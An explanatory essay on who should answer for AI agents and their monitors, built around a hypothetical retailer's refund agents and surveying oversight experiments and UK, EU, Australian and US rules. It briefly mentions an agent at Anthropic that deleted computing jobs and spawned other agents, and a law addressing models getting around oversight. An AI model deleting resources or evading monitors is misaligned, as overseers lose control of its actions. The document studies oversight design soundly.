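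If the agent had a rule about mismatched names and ignored it, the boots case is a compliance failure, and the provider must answer for it. So must the head of refunds, whose role includes preventing wrong refunds. Baum and colleagues accept this result. In their view, two parties can each owe a full account, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. But "the provider" here is two parties, the retailer's product team and the monitor's supplier, so the customer might have three parties to ask, and someone would have to decide which answers first.

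The retailer's case is also more complicated than the one Baum and colleagues analyse. They consider a single person who supervises one or more agents, and they set aside cases where the supervisor is an institution or where several people share the oversight. At the retailer, three teams shared it. If the retailer had named nobody, the argument would not have shown which team must answer for the missed failure. Naming the head of refunds brings the case closer to theirs, provided that she actually supervises the agents.

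A critic might add that she is merely unlucky, since two managers could write equally careful instructions and only one might meet a case that the instructions did not cover. Baum and colleagues reply that both managers have the same duty to answer for such harms, whatever happens. In their view, luck affects only how good an answer each can give, and a manager can be excused for gaps that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They admit that their account redistributes luck without removing it, and they regard some exposure to luck as part of holding a role. This reply is fair in theory, but with five misses a day the head of refunds would have to give about 1,800 explanations a year, and her employer may sometimes confuse explaining a failure with being at fault for it.

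The paperwork could also create an illusion of control. The retailer could produce a well-written agenda and a full calendar of inspections while the agents carried on as before. Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their account prevents this. They claim only that it makes a sham easier to recognise, because real instructions include reasons, real inspections cover patterns across many actions, and the person in charge must answer even if she completed all the paperwork. Recognising a sham still depends on someone looking. Baum and colleagues also argue that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if the systems cannot support real oversight, and they think the evidence so far suggests that current systems fall short.

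### An owner or a scapegoat

The most serious objection to naming one person as responsible is that this person may become a scapegoat. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), American aviation rules make pilots legally responsible for a flight even while software is flying the plane, and courts have consistently upheld this. Pilots can therefore take the blame for failures in a system they only partly controlled.

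The retailer could easily arrange the same thing. It could put the head of refunds' name on a form, let the risk team set the threshold and the finance department set the number of reviewers, and dismiss her when a newspaper reported the missing refunds. Blaming her would protect the people who had made those choices. Strict answerability might even help the retailer do this, because the retailer could demand an account from her without first showing that she had done anything wrong.

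Naming nobody also has a drawback. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and Thompson argues that this made its report a poorer guide for later decision-makers. He recommends that organisations name overseers before anything goes wrong and have them find and correct faults in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect that job.

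Whether such a person is a scapegoat depends on the powers she holds. Thompson requires overseers to be independent enough not to act under pressure and knowledgeable enough not to act in ignorance. He admits that the two requirements can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from colleagues they come to depend on. He would give some overseers only the power to recommend changes, which seems too weak if the organisation also means to blame them for the results.

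If the head of refunds could have lowered the threshold, hired more reviewers or stopped the agents, she had the earlier chance to take precautions that Baum and colleagues describe, and it is fair to ask her about the boots. But if she asked for a threshold of 60 and the finance director refused to pay for the extra reviewers, he should be the one to explain the missing $120 to the customer.

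## What a named owner must be able to do, and whether naming one helps

The retailer can quickly name the head of refunds as the owner of its agents, but whether she can prevent the next wrong payment depends on what else the retailer gives her. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says of AI workflows, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that the named person must be able to change or suspend the workflow, which is harder to arrange than naming someone.

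### What makes ownership real

An owner needs the authority to stop the agents without asking anyone. A complete stop would hold up every refund, so the head of refunds might put it off too long. She would find it easier to cut off only the agents' access to the payment system and let them keep preparing refunds for later. ITPro recommends that businesses test how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority. If the retailer needed two hours to reach the one engineer who could do it, the agents would take another 8,300 actions.

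She also needs evidence that does not come from the monitor, because its alerts don't show what it missed. Complaints are one source. The monitor misses about 35 harmful actions a week, and if half of them led to a complaint, she would have about 17 cases to study. Random checks of unflagged records would find far fewer. But complaints come late, as the one about the coat did, so she should also be able to see bank records and the carrier's tracking data.

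The named owner must know how returns work and understand error rates well enough to see that a threshold of 70 means about five misses a day. IMDA recommends training the people who oversee agents to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy.

The owner also needs time. Rechecking 30 dismissed alerts a week, at five minutes each, would take her two and a half hours. If her bonus depends on fast refunds, she has a reason not to spend that time. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for employees to accept a system's output.

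The agents run 168 hours a week and she works about 40, so she is off duty three-quarters of the time. A deputy must therefore have the same power to stop them. IMDA also suggests denying an action by default when nobody can reach the human supervisors.

Finally, when she leaves, her successor will inherit the threshold of 70. Unless she wrote down her reasons, he will not know whether it was a deliberate compromise or the supplier's default. The agents' work needs a similar record. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says it should show, among other things, who or what started a task, what evidence the agent relied on, what it changed and which checks it passed.

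### How an agent's identity record can carry a person's name

Companies already keep an identity record for each employee's login, which determines what that person may see and change. IMDA recommends that every agent also have one, with a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities. The record should also show the capacity in which the agent acts, such as independently or on behalf of a particular user.

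The record for one refund agent might show that the agent acts for the retailer and may read orders and pay refunds of up to $500. It would also list the head of refunds as the agent's sponsor, the person accountable for that access. If the payment system stored the agent's identity with every payment, an investigator looking for the missing $180 could trace the payment to the agent, and then to its sponsor.

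IMDA would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Of these, only a human user is a person who can be asked to explain a payment. The retailer already had three departments when the coat refund went wrong, and a supervising agent may have another agent above it. The retailer should therefore require every such chain to end with a named employee.

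Names also go out of date. The retailer could link the agents' records to its staff records, so that sponsorship passes to the deputy when the sponsor leaves. It could also make the agents' permission to pay expire unless the sponsor renews it. IMDA similarly advises that permissions should generally last for a limited time or a single session.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this idea to an agent that runs its monthly payroll, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employees' records it may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside it. This links the director to a decision she made that month, but it doesn't show how carefully she read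 the credential.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have gaps. Most were built for single individuals, so they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents. The agent that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic, for example, started other agents.

### Who owns what in the refund system

The refund system is too large to assign to one named owner because it involves at least five kinds of decision. A retailer of this size could divide them as follows.

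| What needs an owner | Owner | What the owner decides | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents | Head of refunds | What they may pay without approval, and when to pause or restart them | Her deputy |
| The monitor | Head of risk | Which records it reads, and when to update or replace it | A senior risk analyst |
| The threshold and the number of reviewers | Chief operating officer | How many misses and false alarms the retailer will accept | Chief executive |
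| The release of a new version | Chief operating officer | Whether a changed agent or monitor goes live, after both heads have reported on it | Nobody, so the release waits |
| The response to an incident | Duty manager in customer operations | Whether to cut off payments at once, at any hour | The next manager on the rota |

The same person should set the threshold and the number of reviewers, because a threshold of 50 needs 54 reviewers, while a threshold of 70 needs 12. If one person chose the threshold and another set the budget, the retailer could end up with 5,094 alerts a day and 12 people to read them.

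This division determines who must explain each of the two missed refunds. The monitor scored the boots refund at 62, below the threshold of 70, so the chief operating officer has to justify that threshold. The monitor could not have caught the coat refund at any reasonable threshold because the record lacked a tracking number, so the head of risk has to explain that miss. Customers should not have to work out who is responsible, so the head of refunds should answer them first and get the explanation from her colleagues.

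### Should one person own both the agent and its monitor?

Until now the head of refunds has owned both systems, which has advantages. She cannot say that the coat was another team's problem, as each of the three teams could when they shared the work. She can also choose the cheapest repair in either system, whereas separate owners of the agent and the monitor might each wait for the other to pay. Lowering the threshold to 50 would add thousands of dollars a day in wages, while an engineer might need only a few days to write a rule that makes the agent compare tracking numbers.

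The argument against a single owner is that she may benefit from a weak monitor. If the retailer judges her by how quickly and cheaply she issues refunds, every alert counts against her. Raising the threshold to 90 would cut the wage bill immediately, but the extra misses would only show up weeks later, as complaints. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that nobody should oversee an AI system if they benefit from having its output approved. A single owner could also build the same mistake into both systems. If she believes mismatched names are harmless, she may tell the agent to ignore them and the monitor not to flag them.

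The retailer is large enough to separate the two jobs, and it should, as long as someone senior to both owners can settle their disputes. A shop with one manager cannot separate the jobs, but it could ask its accountant to check a sample of refunds every month, which would at least involve someone who gains nothing from approving them.

### How Singapore's framework divides the duties

IMDA's framework, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, illustrates how an organisation might divide duties among four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the process for escalating problems. Product teams design, build and test the agents and monitor them after launch. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users follow the organisation's policies, attend training and report faults.

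IMDA presents this scheme as an illustration, and a company would need to add to it. The people who build an agent also monitor it, which creates the conflict of interest just described. The scheme also assigns work to groups instead of individuals, so the retailer could adopt it in full and still have the same argument about the coat. PwC Singapore's arrangement addresses the second problem by adding a use case owner, but the conflict of interest remains because the team that built the application also monitors it, although a separate team advises on risk.

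Duties towards other companies belong in contracts. IMDA recommends that these contracts cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and that an organisation reconsider the deployment if they leave gaps. It also advises organisations to ask suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, and to provide technical features such as separate identities and logs. If a supplier cannot provide them, the organisation can use another supplier or limit what the agent can access. The retailer could apply this advice to its monitor by asking the supplier to state the miss rate in writing.

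Version 1.5 also advises organisations to track how often the people who review agents' actions reject or change what an agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to decide (the response time). IMDA treats a low override rate as a possible sign that reviewers approve everything automatically, and short response times as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. An organisation can easily collect both figures from its existing logs.

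Both figures are easy to misread. Only one in a thousand of the retailer's actions is harmful, so if it sent all of them for approval, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. That reviewer would fail the test Hvizdalova described to ITPro, which is that people who approve 99% of what an AI system proposes are probably a rubber stamp. A high dismissal rate is also ambiguous, because about 91% of the monitor's alerts are false. An excellent reviewer may dismiss 91% of them, only nine points less than someone who dismisses every alert unread.

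The retailer should therefore compare each reviewer's dismissal rate with the rate it expects and with her colleagues' rates. IMDA suggests looking for people whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If eleven reviewers dismiss about 91% of their alerts and the twelfth dismisses 99.5%, someone should find out why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which the organisation plants known errors among the cases and counts how many the reviewer catches.

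They also warn that such measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may work to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer whose manager demanded more overrides could easily produce them by rejecting refunds that customers were owed.

### How many organisations have an owner

Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, and a third did not know whom to contact when something went wrong with AI. Asana sells software for organising work, so it gains if managers worry about unclear responsibilities. According to ITPro, the Wharton business school's 2025 report on AI adoption found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI. ITPro does not say who paid for the report.

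The two figures measure different things, although ITPro treats the second as support for the first. A company may have an owner whom its workers don't know to call, or a chief AI officer but nobody who answers for the refund agents. Neither figure measures how many people with a title could stop an agent, so the share of organisations with real ownership may be well below two-thirds.

### Does naming someone make them more careful?

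People can overlook a machine's mistakes even when the correct information is in front of them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes giving 80 students a simulated flying task. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

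The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, of which students followed an average of 3.92. It still raised their overall accuracy from about 84% to about 89%. The retailer's monitor may likewise improve results overall while reducing attention to whatever it does not flag.

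Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. She assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs, with 48 individuals and 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot operated the controls while a co-pilot helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems. She told both that they were responsible for the watching. Adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events were missed or how many wrong instructions were followed. Across all the groups, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

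The same experiment tested some simpler remedies. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped with only one kind. Students who received this explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. That limits how much such training could help the retailer, whose missed coat and boots refunds were failures of the second kind. The experiment may understate how well people check at work, because the co-pilots had arithmetic to distract them and none of the students stood to lose a job.

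In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published experiments on accountability, meaning that people know they will have to justify themselves, among people supervising automated systems. In the better-known one (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced errors there too.

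Wilkins points out that in this earlier research the experimenter was present as an authority figure. The head of refunds' boss is not with her all day. Wilkins therefore told half of a group of 40 people to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. They then played a computer game alongside an automated partner. The two halves differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, even with no authority figure in the room. But he measured 11 things in a small sample and calls the result inconclusive.

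Two other experiments were less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots on simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found afterwards that pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation, but this does not show that a company can create that feeling by assigning a title. Careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with.

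In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. They gave one group only general information, told another that the system could make errors, and told a third that they were responsible for the decision. People told about errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but people told they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. Those who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose better applicants.

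Kupfer's third group comes closest to what the retailer would do if it only wrote a name on a form. People told only that they were responsible still did not know where to look. The retailer would probably gain more by showing its reviewers records of past misses, such as the mismatched names on the boots return. The experiments with positive results suggest that accountability can help if people expect someone to question them, but those experiments were short, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

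What the owner has to answer for also matters. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) distinguish accountability for outcomes, where others judge a person only by the results, from accountability for process, where they judge how the person reached a decision. They report that research suggests outcome accountability produces less accurate judgements than process accountability. Researchers worry that people who fear being judged by results become anxious, think less carefully and stick with decisions that have already gone wrong.

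Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock came to a similar view in their 1999 review of experiments on accountability, most of which did not involve machines. They found that people thought more carefully when they had to explain how they decided than when they had to defend a particular result. As Wilkins summarises the review, the benefits were greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to answer for the decision, and when the audience was unknown. They could not simply tell such an audience what it wanted to hear, so they had to think the question through.

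Judging the retailer's head of refunds by results would also reward luck. The monitor misses 35 harmful actions in an average week, but the number could easily be 28 or 42 by chance. A manager who congratulated her for 28 and reprimanded her for 42 would be reacting to chance. It would be better to tell her in advance that she will have to explain which complaints she studied, what she changed and why. The retailer still has to count the wrong payments, because a careful process that keeps losing customers' money needs replacing.

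### What supervision does to the supervisor

An owner who starts with the right skills may lose them by supervising agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

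They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also argue that people who let an agent do the work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so they become worse at judging its output. New employees may never learn to judge it. After a few years, the retailer could have 12 reviewers who have never matched a parcel to an order by hand.

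The agents themselves might then get worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that act correctly, and those summaries would make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

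Their position paper draws on other people's research. Its most relevant evidence is Dhanorkar and colleagues' study of experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. The developers saved effort by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became so distant from the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems. The paper also cites less relevant evidence, such as a finding that people who wrote essays with an AI system's help had reduced brain connectivity.

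The results of a trial by eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, are more encouraging. Over ten months, 45 security analysts asked the AI model GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, and only 4% were requests for a recommendation on what to do. The analysts mostly used it to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. But they each asked fewer than two questions a week on average, and they chose when to ask. A reviewer facing 90 alerts in a shift has much less control over how she uses the system.

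Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, often as part of a long plan the person has to keep in mind. This is a good reason to expect fatigue, but weaker evidence of lasting skill loss, which researchers could show only by following the same supervisors for years.

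Some companies already try to reduce fatigue by having their agents ask for fewer approvals. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, can read files without asking permission, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. A developer's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a system command can last for a whole project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language and can ask again if an already approved command later looks suspicious. Fewer requests leave people more attention for riskier steps, but also make them more dependent on the software that decides what looks suspicious.

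Reducing the number of approvals does not preserve reviewers' skill, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. If each of the retailer's 12 reviewers spent one day a month handling returns by hand, it would cost about $1,920 a month in wages, slightly more than one day of alert review. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. Recording a view first could help with alerts, because a reviewer who had already judged the refund from the parcel and order records would be less likely to accept the monitor's score without thinking. It would also slow each review, so the retailer would need more than 12 reviewers or have to leave some alerts unread.

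## Rules that require a named person

The retailer chose to name its head of refunds. British, European and American law probably did not require this, because the rules requiring organisations to assign a person apply to particular industries or uses of AI, and ordinary shop refunds are not among them. A bank or government agency that ran similar agents might be required to name someone.

These rules differ in whom an organisation must name, what that person is responsible for, what powers they must have and what happens if they fail. Only some make anyone responsible for the monitor as well as the agent.

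| Rule | Who must be named | For what | Powers | What follows a failure | Does it cover the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (British finance) | A manager whom the regulator has approved | An area of the business | Enough to control that area | The regulator can fine or ban her | Yes, if it belongs to her area |
| EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | One or more people who oversee the system | The system while in use | To override and stop it | The company can face a fine | Often only as part of the system |
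| Australian government policy | An owner for each AI use within its scope | That use | Left largely to the agency | No fine | Depends on how the agency defines the use |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | Executives and a board committee | Systemic risks from the model | Staff, money, information and computing power | The company can face a fine if it breaches the Act | Yes, if the developer uses it as a safety measure |
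| California's frontier AI law | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | The company can face a fine | Partly, through the developer's published plans |
| White House accord (six AI companies) | A board committee | Internal controls | Left to the company | No legal penalty | Only if the company counts it as a control |
| US market access rule (stockbrokers) | The chief executive | A yearly certificate that controls comply | Direct control by the broker | The regulator can penalise the firm | Yes |

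### Senior managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank executives, because they could rarely show which executive was responsible for a decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and to most other financial firms by the end of 2019. A firm needs a regulator's approval before anyone takes up a senior management function, and it must give the regulator a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

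Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can act against a senior manager for a failure in her area if it proves that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect.

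Suppose a British bank used the retailer's agents and monitor to refund disputed card payments. One payment to the wrong customer would not be enough for the regulator to punish the senior manager. The regulator would first have to show that the bank had broken a rule, perhaps by keeping inadequate controls, and would then examine what the manager had done. She would have a good defence if she knew that a threshold of 70 meant about five misses a day, had compared it with other thresholds and had arranged quick repayment. Her defence would be much weaker if she had kept the supplier's default threshold and never asked what the monitor missed. The regulator would therefore judge how she managed the risk, the kind of accountability that Hoffmann and colleagues associate with more accurate judgements.

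The regime also requires a senior manager who delegates a responsibility to choose an appropriate person and oversee that person's work. A monitor is not a person, so she can use one to check refunds but cannot delegate responsibility for the checking to it. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation" in November 2026, according to Legal 500. He argued that the underlying problem, an agent whose aims differ from those of the person it acts for, is old, and he did not call for new regulations.

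Regulators do penalize individuals under these rules, though the best-known technology case did not involve AI. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. A company in TSB's parent group had supplied the system, and the PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a supplier's word about its monitor's miss rate takes a similar risk.

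The regime has no separate senior management function for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes how the FCA once consulted on whether to create a specific responsibility for it. Both regulators later told the Treasury Committee that firms did not need a dedicated AI manager. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function in many firms, since that manager normally runs their technology. It adds that many people may help approve an AI tool and monitor its performance.

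The bank's head of operations might run the refund agents while its chief risk officer ran the monitor. The regime would cover both systems, because it makes managers responsible for areas of the business, whatever technology those areas use. But each manager could claim that the missing tracking numbers were the other's responsibility, unless the bank had settled this in their statements of responsibilities.

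### How much checking is reasonable

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms consumers. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post by Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in those firms are "on the hook" for such harm. Managers knew that they would be held accountable, but not what would satisfy the regulator. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to clarify this.

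Most participants at three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed guidance or rules on AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Some suggested that regulators share examples of good and bad practice instead. The participants also thought that agents challenged the idea of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves or checks what the system does. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system could do.

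The FCA's board had commissioned Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to study how AI might change retail finance by 2030. His review, published on 6 July 2026, concluded that the existing regulatory framework was still fit for purpose and made seven priority recommendations. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* sets out the review's five levels of autonomy, which range from a person operating the AI system to a person only observing while the system acts and keeps a log. The bank's refund agents would be at the observing end, where a senior manager has the least direct knowledge of each decision. The review still left the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, but A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

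On 19 October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, which contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. The FCA had promised such examples in March in response to the Treasury Committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to question how their firm uses the technology. The board should set the level of risk it will accept and receive regular information about results. The compliance, risk and audit teams should have the expertise to challenge the use of AI and the authority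 to intervene. At the bank, the chief risk officer's staff should therefore be able to stop a faulty refund agent even if operations wants to keep it running.

Some of the poor practice resembles the retailer's quarrel. According to the National Law Review, firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, so employees had no clear way to escalate a risk when it emerged or to challenge a decision. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability. Rusu (2026), the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also criticised firms that deployed AI first and added governance later, in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech she gave on the day of publication. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to set up accountability and escalation routes before they deploy agents, and that it encourages them to keep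 an inventory of their agents.

The FCA criticised firms that did not adapt their monitoring when their AI systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA also warned that human review can create false comfort while the underlying fault remains. If the bank's reviewers kept correcting the same error in its refund agents, the FCA would expect the bank to consider fixing the agents or using them differently.

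The October examples only partly answer the Treasury Committee. They describe how well-run firms behave, but they give no general standard for judging whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable or how often a manager should test a monitor. That is understandable, since an acceptable rate for fraud alerts could be reckless for a system that moves pensions, but it leaves managers to learn the limits from enforcement. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, which predates the examples, noted that no enforcement case had yet set a precedent for overseeing AI, and the examples cannot set that precedent. The FCA does not plan to seek more powers for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee on 13 October that his priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

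### What British firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026, reports its fourth survey on the subject with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and they describe those firms rather than the whole industry.

Most of the 105 firms surveyed had deployed agents, but only about two had given them broad autonomy. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence on how senior managers answer for agents that act alone, which is the bank's situation with the retailer's refund system.

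Lewis Silkin reports that most firms had formal accountability structures, usually with business leaders and executives responsible for AI systems and their outputs. It also reports that 94% had company-wide AI policies and 84% had central forums for governing AI or the risks of their models. A different 84% figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which surveyed 118 firms. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84% of those firms had an accountable person for their AI framework. But most of them listed three or more accountable people or bodies, which could lead to a dispute like the one between the retailer's three teams.

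In the 2026 survey, firms widely reported human approval and reviews before launch, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. This is a weakness for a manager who must take reasonable steps, because she cannot stop a failure if nobody looks for it.

Firms also knew far less about the systems they had bought. For systems built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for bought systems. For the most important bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts, though some of these firms may also have tested the systems. In its October examples, the FCA criticises firms that accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, and Abarca's fine shows that a regulator can hold an individual responsible for supervising a supplier poorly.

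### People who oversee high-risk AI in the European Union

The EU AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two companies. Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

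Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor how the system works, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

These conditions require more than naming an overseer, because someone who cannot intervene lacks the authority that the Act requires. But the Act does not require a single senior person to answer for the whole system. A company could comply by training a group of reviewers and letting them stop the system, and still have no accountable owner who could change the threshold or hire more staff. If the arrangements fail, the company can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not impose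 that fine on the overseers.

Some of the Act's requirements also assume that people can notice problems an automated system misses, which experiments suggest is difficult. Learning about automation bias did not help the students Skitka tested notice what their automated aid failed to announce, so an overseer could know about the bias and still miss a problem when the monitor raises no alert. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no significant benefit from adding a second person, but her pairs worked together on the same task. Separate checks could work better if neither person sees the other's answer first.

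The high-risk list includes systems that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. It does not include refund agents. If the retailer used another agent to sort job applications, it would have to assign people to oversee that system, including any monitor built into it. A separate monitor, bought later from another company, might not itself be high-risk, in which case these two articles would not give anyone a specific duty to oversee it.

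The list can lead to odd results for monitors. Its entry on creditworthiness excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud, so the duties that apply to a bank's lending system may not apply to its fraud monitor. But the list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the retailer used one to find reviewers who dismissed too many alerts, that system could count as high-risk while the monitor that raised the alerts did not.

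None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Owners of AI uses in the Australian government

Australia comes closer to requiring an accountable owner, but only within government. The first version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* required agencies to designate officials accountable for carrying out the policy. The second version, which took effect in December 2025, also requires an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope and an internal register of those uses. The scope depends on factors such as the effect on the public, so minor office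 uses can fall outside it.

A register that lists uses rather than software is more likely to give a monitor an owner. If a benefits agency ran the retailer's system and registered "paying refunds" as one use, the same owner would answer for the agents and the monitor, whereas the monitor might have no owner if the agency registered only "a refund agent". The policy applies through government administration and imposes no fines, so its effect depends on whether senior officials and auditors check the register. Singapore's framework, which businesses follow voluntarily, has the same limitation.

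### Duties on companies that build AI models

The retailer's agents depend on a language model that another company developed, and separate rules apply to the largest developers. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

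The code divides responsibility for these risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The following arrangement is sufficient under the code. A board committee oversees how the company handles the risks. The executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work but must not run those activities. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, gives the board assurance that the arrangements work. The company must provide these people with suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

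This arrangement handles the conflict of interest at the retailer well. The head of refunds would own the risk, and an executive with no refund target would watch how she managed it. The code also treats monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safety measure, so the responsibilities it assigns cover a developer's own monitors. They do not cover a monitor the retailer has bought for its refunds, even if the agents use a signatory's model.

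American states have mostly regulated the developer as a company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe the internal governance practices used to carry it out and how the developer manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. The second requirement concerns monitoring more directly than anything in Article 14 of the EU Act, but California does not require the developer to name a person responsible for meeting it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the company.

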